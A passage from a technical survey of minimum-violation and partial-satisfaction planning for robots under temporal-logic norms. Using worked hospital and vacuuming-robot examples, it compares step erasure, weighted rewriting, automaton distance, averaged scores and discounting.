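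But the ordering is odd, because a one-step return is surely the most abrupt of these manoeuvres and yet gets the lowest penalty. Erasure measures how much of the trajectory someone would have to ignore, which is less when the return is short. Tůmová mentions that one can get around this by writing separate rules for returns of different lengths and giving each its own penalty.

The weight given to violation relative to distance matters just as much. Both planners put violation first, so they take any detour that avoids even one violating step. A planner could instead add a penalty p to the distance for each violating step. Suppose the simulated car in the second row of the table could have driven round an obstacle, as it did in the third. It would have had to choose between 30 cells with no violation and 22 cells with four violating steps. The detour is better only if 22 + 4p is more than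 30, so p must be greater than 2. If p were less than 2, the car would drive on the wrong side of the road to save eight cells.

*On the Design of Penalty Structures for Minimum-Violation LTL Motion Planning* (Schluter, Schillinger and Bürger, 2018) later examined this kind of choice. Weights are also now part of the standard description of the problem. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines it by giving each rule a weight and a place in a hierarchy, and the planner must minimise the resulting penalties.

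Most applications are still to cars. *Minimum violation scLTL motion planning for mobility on demand* extends the level of violation to a self-driving car whose passenger's request conflicts with the rules of the road. The car replans as it drives.

### The formula decides what counts as one violation

Equivalent formulas give the same count, but two norms that sound equally strict can give very different counts. The comparison below follows from Tůmová's definition but is not in her thesis.

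If the norm is "the room is always clean" and a mess stays on the floor for five steps, each of those steps violates the norm by itself. All five must be removed to satisfy the norm, so the score is 5. Cleaning up sooner would lower the score.

Now take "answer every request at the next step", or G (request → X answer). A patient calls at step 0, so the answer is due at step 1, but the robot answers at step 6, five steps late. The automaton from earlier, with its states "nothing owed", "answer owed" and "broken", can get through this trajectory in two ways:

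- It reads the request for free and moves to "answer owed". It then pays to ignore steps 1 to 5 and reads the answer at step 6. The price is 5.
- It pays to ignore step 0, so it never registers the request and stays in "nothing owed". Everything after that is free. The price is 1.

The measure uses the smaller count, so the score is 1. It would also be 1 if the answer came one step late, fifty steps late or never. Once the robot has missed the deadline, the planner has no reason under the norm to send it to the patient, and if going there takes time or energy, the planner will leave the patient waiting. If three patients call at step 0, ignoring that one step removes the robot's obligation to answer any of them.

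Duration weighting doesn't help, because it adds the length of the erased step to the score, not the length of the delay. The designer can instead define a proposition "overdue", which is true from the step at which an answer is due until the robot gives it, and write the norm as G ¬overdue. In the example it is true at steps 1 to 5, so the score is 5, and every further step of delay adds 1. Both formulas require the robot to answer at the next step, and they differ only in how they score a robot that doesn't.

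The choice of formula therefore affects the measure. Either version works for a planner that only looks for compliant plans, but if the planner counts violations, whoever writes the norms has to decide whether a late answer is better than none, and then check that the smallest erasure reflects that decision.

### Where erasing steps does not work

Tůmová applies the count to finite trips, and it works only when they are finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuuming robot runs forever, so its count grows without limit under every policy, and the total is no more useful than the probability of compliance.

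She also restricts the count to safety rules, which can only be broken at a definite step. "Eventually deliver the medicine" isn't one of them on an open-ended trip, because the robot could always deliver later. If the trip ends without a delivery, erasing steps doesn't produce one. Tůmová treats an empty trajectory as breaking no rule, so one could stretch the definition and erase the whole trip. But then a robot that searches for the patient for 100 steps and fails would score 100, while one that gives up after 10 would score 10.

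Her planner avoids the problem by requiring the robot to reach the goal and counting violations only among the trips that do. She leaves rules that require the robot to achieve something, such as surveillance duties, to future work. Those rules need a score too. A hospital robot with five deliveries to make and enough battery for three should get more credit for making three than for making none.

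## Giving credit for partly satisfied specifications, from 2015

To score an unfinished task under a norm like "eventually deliver the medicine", a planner needs a measure of partial satisfaction, which gives credit for the part of the specification that a trajectory fulfils. Counting violating steps does not work because no single step breaks such a norm.

Suppose the hospital robot must deliver medicine and, at a later step, report to the front desk, written F (deliver ∧ X F report). Its battery is too low to do both. Plan X delivers the medicine and drives home without reporting. Plan Y reports and drives home without delivering the medicine. Most people would immediately choose plan X because they know what medicine is for, but the formula doesn't include that information.

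Two groups published planners for such cases in 2015. Both used co-safe LTL, whose formulas a robot can satisfy once and for all in finite time. "Eventually deliver" is co-safe, but "always keep to the speed limit" is co-safe only if the run has a fixed length.

### Pricing departures from the specification

Tůmová's planner erases steps. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, let the planner rewrite them instead. The user gives each proposition p a price c(p). The robot's run leaves a record of which propositions were true, with a new entry each time they change. The planner may replace any entry with another, and it pays for every proposition that it adds or removes. Replacing entry σ with entry τ costs

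η(σ, τ) = the sum of c(p) over all propositions p that appear in exactly one of σ and τ.

The distance to satisfaction is the lowest total weight of the changes needed to turn the record into one of the same length that satisfies the formula. This measure is sound as long as every proposition's weight is above zero. If a proposition had a weight of zero, the planner could add it wherever the formula needed it, and a violation would score 0.

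Unlike erasing, which can only remove something the robot did, rewriting can also add something it failed to do, so it can assign a penalty to an undelivered medicine. Suppose the penalty is 10 for adding a delivery and 1 for adding a report. Plan X's record is "nothing, deliver, nothing", and the lowest-penalty repair is to write a report into the last entry, for a penalty of 1. Plan Y's record is "nothing, report, nothing", and it needs a delivery in the first entry, for a penalty of 10, so Plan X is better. If the user swaps the two penalties, X's total is 10 and Y's is 1, so Plan Y is better.

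The method penalizes broken prohibitions and missed goals on the same scale. In an example from Lahijanian and colleagues, a robot must not go on the carpets until it has reached the slippers, but the only way to the slippers leads over a carpet. The penalty is 1 for crossing the carpet and 10 for not reaching the slippers, so the robot crosses. The record gets a new entry only when something changes, so the penalty for crossing is 1 however long it takes.

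The planner labels each transition of the automaton with what the robot observes and what the automaton reads in its place, and gives the transition a weight of η. It then combines this automaton with a map, as usual, and searches for the path with the lowest total weight, using the difficulty of driving the path to break ties. The automaton needs no extra states, and the search takes polynomial time.

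Lahijanian and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car-like robot in an office building with five marked regions, p0 to p4. The doors to p0 and p1 were closed. The penalty for missing a region was 3 for p1, 2 for p3, and 1 for each of the others.

- Told to visit all five in order, the robot visited p2, p3 and p4, at a price of 4.
- Told to visit either p1 and then p3, or p0 and then p4, it went only to p4, at a price of 1, because p0 was cheaper to miss than p1.
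- In the third task it had to reach p2 before passing over p3 or p4, and then visit either p0, or p1 followed by p3. Obstacles forced it over one of the forbidden regions. It chose p4, the cheaper one, and stopped at p2, at a price of 2.

Planning took between 2 and 4 seconds on average. When the robot had to discover the closed doors as it moved, the total rose to between 8 and 23 seconds, but it ended up with the same three penalties. These results show that the planner behaves as the penalties imply, but they don't help a user who doesn't know how heavily to penalize a missed delivery.

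### Progress through the automaton

In *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes give a robot credit for bringing the automaton closer to an accepting state, instead of setting penalties for violations. Their robot has to check every office in a building, and if some doors are closed, it should still check the other offices.

The automaton for "deliver, then report" has three states: "nothing done", "delivered" and "finished". Plan X ends in "delivered", one step short of "finished". Plan Y stays in "nothing done", two steps short, because a report before the delivery doesn't count. The measure ranks Plan X higher, but only because delivery comes first in the specification. If the hospital wanted the robot to report before delivering, the same measure would rank Plan Y higher, even though it leaves the patient without medicine.

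Lacerda and colleagues refine the step count. They assume that a step is easier to bring about if more observations trigger it, where an observation is a combination of true and false propositions. With n(q, q′) for the number of observations that take the automaton from state q to q′, the distance is 0 in an accepting state and otherwise

d(q) = the smallest value of d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′) over all states q′ that can follow q.

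If the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, the distance is the number of states in the automaton. In the example, two of the four possible observations trigger each step, so the distances are 1, 1/2 and 0. Each time the automaton makes a move it cannot undo, the robot earns a reward equal to the drop in distance, and it never loses reward.

The robot works in an MDP, so the planner compares policies. It first maximizes the probability of completing the task, then maximizes expected progress, and finally minimizes expected cost, such as travel time. The order matters because a planner that only minimized cost might make the task impossible as early as it could, since that would end the run. Maximizing progress alone can produce a policy that reliably gets close to completing the task but can never complete it.

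In their simulated office, the robot had to visit three rooms without first blocking a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and one shortcut ended at the fire exit with probability 0.2. The policy avoided the shortcut and, whenever the robot found a door closed, sent it to the nearest unvisited room. The robot completed the task with probability 0.729, the chance that all three doors are open. The expected time was 13.8 minutes for a complete run and 6.42 minutes for an incomplete one, since a robot that finds doors closed has less driving to do. Computing the policy took about nine minutes, even though the product had only 21,222 states. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes later proposed a different algorithm for the same three objectives in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*.

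Because credit never goes down, breaking a prohibition carries no penalty of its own. Suppose the robot has visited two rooms and found the third locked. It has nothing more to gain, so it can park in front of the fire exit and keep all its credit. The carpet example goes wrong in the opposite way. Stepping on the carpet puts the automaton in a state from which it can never accept, so fetching the slippers earns no more than standing still and takes longer. Lahijanian and colleagues criticize an earlier planner, which also measured distances in a graph, for likewise refusing to break a rule even when that is the only way to make progress.

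### The share of a specification fulfilled

The product of map and automaton grows quickly when several robots work together. Cardona and Vasile (2022), in *Partial Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore score the STL formula directly. Each comparison with a threshold scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the scores combine as follows:

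| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ | the average of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the higher of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the average of φ's scores over the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ's highest score in the window |

The whole formula scores 1 exactly when the trajectory satisfies it. For the speed limit, the score is the share of steps at which the robot complies, so the four hospital routes score 0.9 (A), 0.4 (B), 0.8 (C) and 0.8 (D). These scores rank the routes in the same order as counting violating steps.

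Plans X and Y both score 1/2. When X delivers, "deliver" holds but "a report follows" doesn't. Just before Y reports, "a report follows" holds but "deliver" doesn't. A robot that does both tasks in the wrong order also scores 1/2, so it gets no extra credit for completing the second task.

Cardona and Vasile offer three ways to plan with these scores. One maximizes the score of the whole formula. The other two try to satisfy whole sub-formulas, starting with the largest, so that the robot finishes one task before it partly completes others. In one test, a robot had to be in two opposite corners of a room during the same twelve time steps. Both sub-formula methods sent it to one of those corners. The method that maximizes the overall score put it in a third corner, where it had started, so it completed neither task.

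This happens because each corner is a rectangle with four bounds, two for each coordinate. In one of the required corners, the robot meets all four of that corner's bounds and two of the other's. In the third corner, it meets three of the bounds for each required corner. Both positions satisfy six of the eight bounds, so they tie. Cardona and Vasile point out that they made the tasks symmetric on purpose and that unequal time windows would break the tie. But even without symmetry, any position meets at least one bound of each pair, so a robot that never moves gets at least half credit for every rectangular region it was supposed to visit.

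They also planned for a team of robots with different sensors on a simulated farm. The team could not complete two of its three missions. The planner that maximizes the overall score reached 0.972 and 0.991 on these. The other two planners scored 0.929 to 0.943 on the first and 0.982 to 0.990 on the second. Only the first planner maximizes this score, so the lower scores don't mean the other plans were worse. An existing planner that maximizes the robustness margin returned −6 and −4. These values show that the team violated both missions, but not how much of the work it did. That planner was also slower, taking 2.1 to 2.3 seconds against 1.5 to 1.9.

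### Splitting a duty

Averaging makes the score depend on how someone writes the norm. Suppose a robot must keep three fire doors clear at all times and file a report at some point:

- G (a ∧ b ∧ c) ∧ F report
- G a ∧ G b ∧ G c ∧ F report

The two formulas are logically equivalent but can give the same robot different scores. One robot keeps all three doors clear but never reports, while another reports but blocks them for the whole run. The first formula gives half the credit for the doors and half for the report, so both robots score 1/2. The second divides the credit into four equal parts, so the first robot scores 3/4 and the second 1/4.

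Cardona and Vasile designed the score so that users can set priorities by placing brackets. In (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∧ φ₃, for example, φ₃ has priority. This works if the person writing the norms knows that brackets affect priority. But the clauses of a rule in a hospital handbook are divided for other reasons, usually readability, so anyone who translates the rule clause by clause will assign priorities without meaning to.

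Automaton distance avoids the problem if the planner first reduces the automaton to its smallest equivalent form, which is the same for both formulas. But a plain count of automaton steps treats all steps as equal. If the errand is "unlock the cabinet, sign the form, deliver the medicine", a robot that stops after signing gets two thirds of the credit even though the patient has received no medicine. Lacerda and colleagues' weights don't correct this, because they depend on how many observations trigger a step, not on how important the step is.

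### Five deliveries with battery for three

The measures also differ in how credit grows as the robot gets more done. Suppose it has five deliveries to make, in any order, and each has a price of 1. The values below follow from the published definitions, but this example does not appear in any of the papers. The maximum price comes from a variant that Lahijanian and colleagues offer for tasks that depend on one another. In this variant, the price of rewriting an entry is the highest price of any proposition in it.

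| Deliveries made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, summed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Price, maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Automaton distance | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Share fulfilled | 0 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

If the penalty for changing an entry is the largest of the penalties for the deliveries added to it, the planner can add all the missing deliveries to one entry and incur only one penalty. A plan that makes four deliveries then scores no better than one that makes none, and a robot with only enough battery for three gains nothing by making them.

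The automaton distance halves with each delivery up to the fourth, because each delivery doubles the number of observations that would complete the task by including all the remaining deliveries at once. The distance still ranks outcomes sensibly, but its uneven spacing distorts choices under uncertainty. Suppose neither of two policies can complete the errand. The first makes one delivery for certain and scores 1/2. The second makes either four deliveries or none, with equal probability, and scores 15/32 on average. The planner chooses the first, although the second makes twice as many deliveries on average. If policies were scored by the share of the formula fulfilled, the second would win by 2/5 to 1/5.

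A designer can fix the automaton distance by leaving out observations that cannot occur, such as two deliveries in the same step. The distance then equals the number of deliveries remaining.

### Grades for a broken "always"

The robust LTL of Tabuada and Neider grades a violation of G p only by how often p holds, so it needs no penalties or weights. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) writes the four grades of violation as 0111 (p fails at finitely many steps), 0011 (p holds and fails infinitely often), 0001 (p holds at only finitely many steps) and 0000 (p never holds). *Being correct is not enough* (2021) derives the same grades by replacing "always" with weaker and weaker operators.

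Robust LTL was meant for specifications of the form "if the surroundings behave, the robot behaves", such as "if the corridor is always clear, the robot always keeps to the speed limit". In ordinary LTL, a single trolley in the corridor makes the condition false, so the robot may speed for ever. In robust LTL, if the corridor is blocked at only finitely many steps, the robot may speed at only finitely many steps, so it must eventually keep to the limit for good.

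Tabuada and Neider prove theorems and report no experimental results. Verifying a system takes time exponential in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the system. The bound on the automaton's size has the same form as for LTL, with powers of 5 in place of powers of 2.

The grades for the hospital routes depend entirely on what happens after step 9. If the robot complies from then on, all four routes tie at 0111. If it repeats its route forever, each route both breaks and respects the limit infinitely often, so all four get 0011.

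Plans X and Y also tie at the lowest grade. "Deliver" and "report" are either true or false, and "eventually" adds no intermediate grades. Robust LTL therefore does not measure how much of an errand a robot has finished. It is useful for distinguishing a lapse from a permanent breach of a norm that a robot is supposed to keep indefinitely.

### Letting the designer state the order

Rules about averages or automaton steps cannot establish that medicine matters more than paperwork, so much of the later work gives the designer better ways to state priorities. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) attaches weights to the parts of an STL formula to express how important a task is or when the robot should preferably do it. *Preferences on partial satisfaction using weighted signal temporal logic specifications* (2023), by Cardona and Vasile, applies such weights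 to partial satisfaction. As an illustration, a weighted average with weights of 10 for delivery and 1 for reporting would give plan X a score of 10/11 and plan Y a score of 1/11, which breaks the tie in favour of X.

Other planners separate what the robot must do from what it may give up. In *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020), a robot has one compulsory mission, such as visiting two common rooms infinitely often, and satisfies optional, possibly conflicting LTL formulas as well as it can. In *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021), the planner can change or delete tasks, and it weighs this against loosening their deadlines.

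These automaton methods are expressive, but Kamale and Vasile (2024) write that they do not easily extend to teams of robots. Work on teams has continued since, including Cardona Calderon's doctoral thesis on planning with partial satisfaction, *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). A 2026 overview by Tumova and colleagues lists weighted STL among the logics inspired by robotics problems.

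In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) have the designer list the fallbacks in order of preference. For the hospital errand, the list could be "deliver, then report; failing that, deliver; failing that, report". A trajectory that achieves the k-th of n options gets a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1), and one that achieves none gets 1. Completing the errand therefore scores 1/4, plan X scores 1/2 and plan Y scores 3/4. In an MDP, the planner minimizes the expected score.

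The designer controls the order of the options but not the spacing between their scores, which depends on the length of the list. Suppose the robot can either deliver for certain without reporting, or try a route that completes the whole errand with probability 0.6 and otherwise achieves nothing. Lower scores are better. With all three options on the list, the certain delivery scores 0.5 and the risky route averages 0.55, so the robot chooses the certain delivery. If the designer removes the last option, "report", the scores become 0.67 and 0.6, and the robot chooses the risky route, even though neither plan could have ended with a report alone.

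## Discounting late violations in uncertain environments, from 2017

Discounting keeps the violation total finite even for a robot that runs forever, such as Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuuming robot. The planner multiplies a violation's penalty by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step that the violation lies in the future. With γ = 0.8, a violating step has a penalty of 1 now, 0.8 at the next step and 0.64 at the one after that.

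Kasenberg and Scheutz posted a planner built on this idea in 2017 and published it in 2018. It handles endless runs and uncertain outcomes, which Tůmová's planner did not. But it counts a late violation as less serious than an otherwise identical early one.

### Discounting the value of a formula

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argued that discounting, long a standard tool of economics, also belongs in systems engineering. They reasoned that if a system never stops, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. They also found that with discounting, small changes to a system cause only small changes in the values of its properties, and that these values can be computed to any desired precision.

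In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) built discounting into the logic itself, giving each formula a value between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a discounting function η that keeps falling towards 0 with each step, such as η(i) = 0.8^i or η(i) = 1/(i + 1). The discounted "eventually p" has the value η(n), where n is the first step at which p holds. The discounted "always p" has the value 1 − η(n), where n is the first step at which p fails, or 1 if p never fails. They wanted to grade the quality of systems, so that a system that answers requests quickly scores higher than one that answers them after long waits, even though both satisfy "every request is eventually answered".

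Subtracting the value of "always" from 1 gives a violation measure. With η(i) = 0.8^i, the four hospital routes score 0.80 (A), 0.64 (B), 0.17 (C) and 0.51 (D), so C is the least bad, followed by D, B and A. Only the first violating step affects the score, so, as with the robustness margin, a robot that has just broken the limit gains nothing by slowing down. Plan B ranks above plan A because it starts speeding one second later, even though it then speeds for six seconds.

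Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, studied a version of this logic in MDPs. They point out that the best policy for a discounted "always p" delays the first failure as long as possible. Combining that with a discounted "eventually" can produce strange plans. For example, a robot might be told to "eventually deliver, and always keep to the speed limit" when it can deliver only by speeding for a moment at the end. The formula's value is the smaller of γ^n, for a delivery at step n, and 1 − γ^m, for a first burst of speeding at step m. Waiting lowers the first number and raises the second. With γ = 0.99 they meet at about step 69, so the best plan is to wait for more than a minute (if steps last a second), then speed and deliver.

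### Keeping or suspending each norm

The planner of Kasenberg and Scheutz adds up violations instead of scoring only the first. At every step the robot either keeps a norm or, as in Tůmová's planner, suspends it and pays the norm's weight w. The violation cost of a run is

w₀ + γ·w₁ + γ²·w₂ + …, where wₜ is w if the robot suspends the norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it.

A follow-up paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), describes the same cost as a discounted count of omitted steps, which is Tůmová's erasure with a discount. If there are several norms, the planner adds up their costs.

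The planner uses the standard product of the MDP and the norms' automata, but each action now pairs a physical action, such as "move east", with a choice to keep or suspend each norm. It first finds the accepting regions, where the robot can stay forever while every automaton accepts. It then uses value iteration to compute the lowest expected violation cost from each state, starting with the states inside the accepting regions and then moving to those outside.

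Value iteration starts from a rough guess of each state's cost and improves it repeatedly. In the form that the follow-up paper gives, the update for a robot in situation s with automaton states q is

V(s, q) ← the lowest value, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min[weights of the suspended norms + γ·V(s′, q′)].

The sum is over the situations s′ that action a can lead to, and the minimum is over the ways to keep or suspend the norms. A suspended norm's automaton has the same state in q′ as in q. Because γ is below 1, errors in the initial guess shrink with every round and the costs converge.

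The accepting regions matter because a plan can have a low violation cost without satisfying the norm. Under "eventually deliver the medicine", a robot could never deliver and never suspend the norm. The automaton would stay in "waiting" for ever, and the violation cost would be zero. The planner therefore permanently assigns the highest possible cost to any state from which the robot can no longer reach an accepting region. That cost is the sum of all the weights divided by 1 − γ, the same as for suspending every norm for ever.

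Inside an accepting region, the behaviour that minimises violation can skip a state that the robot must visit infinitely often. One remedy is to have the robot occasionally take a random action. Kasenberg and Scheutz got better results by keeping only the actions that minimise violation, then searching again for accepting regions that use only those actions.

This planner doesn't penalize late delivery. A delivery at step 1,000 satisfies "eventually deliver" as fully as one at step 10, so both have a cost of 0. Discounted LTL would score the early delivery higher. To make the robot hurry, a designer has to add a deadline or another objective.

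### Reinterpreting the past

In an uncertain environment, a robot can decide to keep a norm and then break it by accident. For example, it may be keeping to a speed limit when its wheels slip on a ramp and carry it over. If its choice to keep the norm stood, the automaton would enter the "broken" state and never leave. The robot therefore reconsiders all its past choices after every transition. It finds the automaton states consistent with what has happened and, for each one, the set of suspensions that leads there with the smallest penalty. It then adds the expected future penalty and adopts the state with the lowest total. In the example, it relabels the slip as a suspended step, incurs the penalty for that step, and goes on obeying the limit.

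The same procedure can also cancel an obligation. Under "answer every request at the next step", suppose a patient calls at step 0 and the robot has not answered by step 1. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1, the robot can suspend step 1 for a penalty of 0.99 and still have to answer, or go back and suspend step 0 for a penalty of 1.00, which removes the obligation. If it has more than about a 1% chance of also being late at step 2, it does better to suspend step 0. This follows from the published rules, though Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss it. As with plain erasure, the designer can prevent this by penalising an "overdue" proposition instead.

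The method's main practical limit is how fast the planning problem grows with the number of norms. Each norm multiplies the number of product states by the number of states in its automaton, and doubles the number of actions. With four norms, each physical action has 16 combinations of keep and suspend, and with ten it has 1,024. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately large sets of norms, and suggest looking for heuristics that pick out the relevant ones.

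### Puddles, glass and a phone call

The simulation used to test the planner had two rooms, a robot and one person, who moved to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step. The discount factor was 0.99. The robot had up to four norms, weighted 1 for keeping all rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, 40,000 for not letting people come to harm, and 5 for not talking to someone who is already speaking.

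With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuums for as long as it can and then recharges, although the rooms get dirty meanwhile. If it let its battery run out it could never vacuum again, so short suspensions save it from a permanent one. The other three scenarios offer a choice between norms:

| Situation | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle that would damage the robot | wait until it evaporates | 2.9701 |
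| | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, no way to warn the person | leave it for even one step | at least 5,001 |
| | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, person on the phone | warn the person, leave the glass | 103.96 |
| | vacuum it | 200 |

The puddle takes three steps to evaporate, so leaving it adds a discounted violation of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes there and cleans. Leaving the glass for one step adds 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk that the person walks in, so the robot removes the glass even though it damages itself doing so.

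In the last scenario the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of the interruption is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100 is the cost of leaving the glass on the floor forever, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The cost of neglecting the cleaning norm therefore can't exceed 100, however long the robot runs.

Kasenberg and Scheutz present the result as a justified interruption, and warning someone about broken glass is hard to object to. Leaving the glass there permanently is less obviously right, and whether the robot does so depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 it leaves the glass, but at 0.999 permanent neglect would cost 1,000, and the robot would do better to vacuum. The two options cost the same when 4γ + 1/(1 − γ) = 200, at a factor of about 0.995. The robot's choice changes even though the glass,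 the person and the four weights stay the same.

### The hospital routes with a discount

For the hospital robot's speed limit, the violation cost is the discounted count of speeding steps. The table assumes a weight of 1 and a robot that complies after step 9.

| Discount factor | A | B | C | D | Order, least bad first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A, then C and D tied, B |
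| 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.74 | 1.84 | 1.93 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.36 | 0.30 | 0.92 | C, A, D, B |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.19 | C, D, B, A |

At γ = 0.8, plan C ranks first even though it speeds for twice as long as plan A, because it speeds only at steps 8 and 9, when violations are weighted 0.17 and 0.13. C ranks above A whenever γ⁸ + γ⁹ is less than γ, which is true for any γ below about 0.91. At γ = 0.5, each violating step outweighs all the later ones together, so the ranking depends only on when each route first breaks the limit, as in discounted LTL.

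Even a discount factor of 0.99 breaks the tie between C and D in favour of C, which exceeds the limit by twice as much as D. A designer who added the discount only to keep totals finite might not expect it to decide close cases.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose the robot can't avoid a violation but can choose when to commit it, and that the violation grows by a factor g for each step of delay. Each step multiplies its discounted size by g·γ, so waiting reduces the discounted size whenever g is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.8 the threshold is 1.25, so a violation that grows by 20% per step is worth postponing. After ten steps it is about six times as large, but its discounted size has fallen by a third. With γ = 0.99 the robot should still put off any violation that grows by less than about 1% per step.

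Discounting can also make a permanent violation count for less than a brief one that starts earlier, because the total penalty for a permanent violation is finite. With γ = 0.8, a robot that speeds for its first two seconds receives a penalty of 1.8, while one that obeys the limit for five seconds and then speeds forever receives 1.64.

The broken-glass example shows how discounting can lead a robot to postpone a task forever. Once the robot has warned the person, leaving the glass adds a penalty of 1 per step and vacuuming adds 200. If the robot vacuums after k steps, the discounted total is 100 + 100 × 0.99^k. The total is 200 if it vacuums at once and about 137 if it waits a hundred steps, and it approaches 100 as the delay grows. At any point, waiting one more step cuts the discounted penalty for vacuuming by 2 and adds only 1 for the dirty floor. Because waiting longer always lowers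 the total, the robot never vacuums.

Discounting also weakens the weights. A weight of 40,000 against 200 puts protecting people before protecting equipment only when the injury is close enough in time. After 528 steps, the larger weight is discounted to 40,000 × 0.99^528, which is slightly less than 200. If the robot could prevent a certain injury 528 steps from now only by damaging itself at once, it would let the injury happen. With one-second steps, that injury is less than nine minutes away.

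### What a step is worth in seconds

A discount factor applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. A factor of 0.8 per second is equivalent to 0.64 over two seconds. Suppose the hospital's planner uses 0.95 with one-second steps, which ranks plan A ahead of C. An engineer then switches to half-second steps for smoother motion and leaves the factor unchanged. The discount over a full second becomes 0.95² ≈ 0.90, which is below the threshold of 0.91, so C moves ahead of A. Raising the factor to √0.95, or about 0.975, would have preserved the ranking.

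Correcting the discount factor isn't always enough. If the vacuuming robot's steps were half as long, the corrected factor would be √0.99, and permanent neglect at a weight of 1 per step would total about 199.5 instead of 100. The interruption adds roughly 4, which takes that option past 200, so the robot would now vacuum the glass if doing so still damaged the robot for only one step. To prevent this, the designer would also have to halve the weight of the cleaning norm, whose total depends on duration, while leaving the weight for a single damaging event unchanged.

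In planners where each step is a move between regions, however long the move, the discount depends on how many regions the robot crosses before the violation. Splitting a corridor into more regions would make a violation at its far end count for less.

### Reasons to discount

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount later violations to keep the totals finite, which lets the planner compare runs that break a norm infinitely often. In their discussion, they call the validity of discounting the wrongness of future violations debatable, and they don't claim that late violations are less wrong.

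A better argument for discounting is that the future is uncertain. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off for good. The chance that it is still running at step t is 0.99^t, so for a fixed plan the expected number of violating steps equals the discounted count with γ = 0.99. Permanent neglect then has a limit of 100 because that is how many steps the robot is expected to run. This interpretation suits a speed limit, since a robot that is off can't speed, but it suits the glass example poorly because the glass stays on the floor after the robot stops.

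Another possible reason to discount late violations is that errors in the model make predictions worse further ahead. An MDP's probabilities already include the uncertainty that its designer knows about, such as the chance that the person changes rooms, so a discount makes sense only as an allowance for these errors. It is a crude allowance, because it reduces the penalty for a distant violation even when the robot can be nearly certain that the violation will happen.

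Alur and colleagues give a reason for discounting that applies when the robot has to learn the probabilities by trial. In their example, a robot in a safe state can choose between an action that keeps it safe for ever and one that has a tiny chance δ per step of taking it to an unsafe state that it can't leave. Under an ordinary "always safe" formula, the right action has a value of 1 and the wrong one, repeated for ever, has a value of 0. If the robot doesn't know how small δ might be, it can't reliably tell the two actions apart in any fixed number of trials. With a discount, the choice hardly matters when δ is tiny. For γ = 0.99 and δ of one in a million, the wrong action lowers the expected value by about 0.0001. They show that a learner can come close to the best policy for any discounted LTL formula, with high probability and a bounded number of mistakes, whereas earlier work had proved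 this impossible for ordinary LTL.

The result is useful to engineers, but the discount makes learning possible by treating a violation that is certain to happen as negligible because it will probably happen late. Whether that is acceptable depends on the norm. If the harm is irreversible, people may care about the difference between a late violation and no violation, which the learner no longer has to distinguish.

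Some planners use discounting without giving late violations less weight. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose rewards and discount factors so that the policy with the highest discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the LTL formula. The discount only helps compute that policy, so the planner's final ranking treats early and late violations alike. However, the ranking cannot distinguish between policies when all of them have zero probability of satisfying the formula.

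### Finite horizons and long-run averages

Kasenberg and Scheutz consider two alternatives to discounting. One is a finite horizon, where the planner counts violations without discounting for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. They expect this to be about as short-sighted as discounting, and their glass scenario supports this. Warning the person and leaving the glass would incur a penalty of 4 for the interruption plus 1 for every step up to the horizon, so the robot would still leave the glass with any horizon shorter than 196 steps.

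A horizon also excludes every later violation from the score. If the hospital planner checked only steps 0 to 7, plan C would score 0 and pass as compliant, so the measure would not be sound for the full ten-step norm. A discounted count remains sound because every step has some weight. Alur and colleagues add that a fixed horizon makes formulas lose their meaning. "Always eventually at the charger" requires a robot to keep returning, while "eventually always at the charger" requires it to settle there. On a run with a last step, both require only that the robot be at the charger at that step.

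The second alternative is the long-run average violation cost per step. It weights early and late violations equally, and it distinguishes a robot that cleans regularly from one that never leaves its charger. But if the violations eventually stop, the average is zero. If the hospital robot complies after step 9, all four routes score 0, even though they all break the norm. If it repeats its route forever, they score 0.1 (A), 0.6 (B), 0.2 (C) and 0.2 (D), the same ranking as the plain count.

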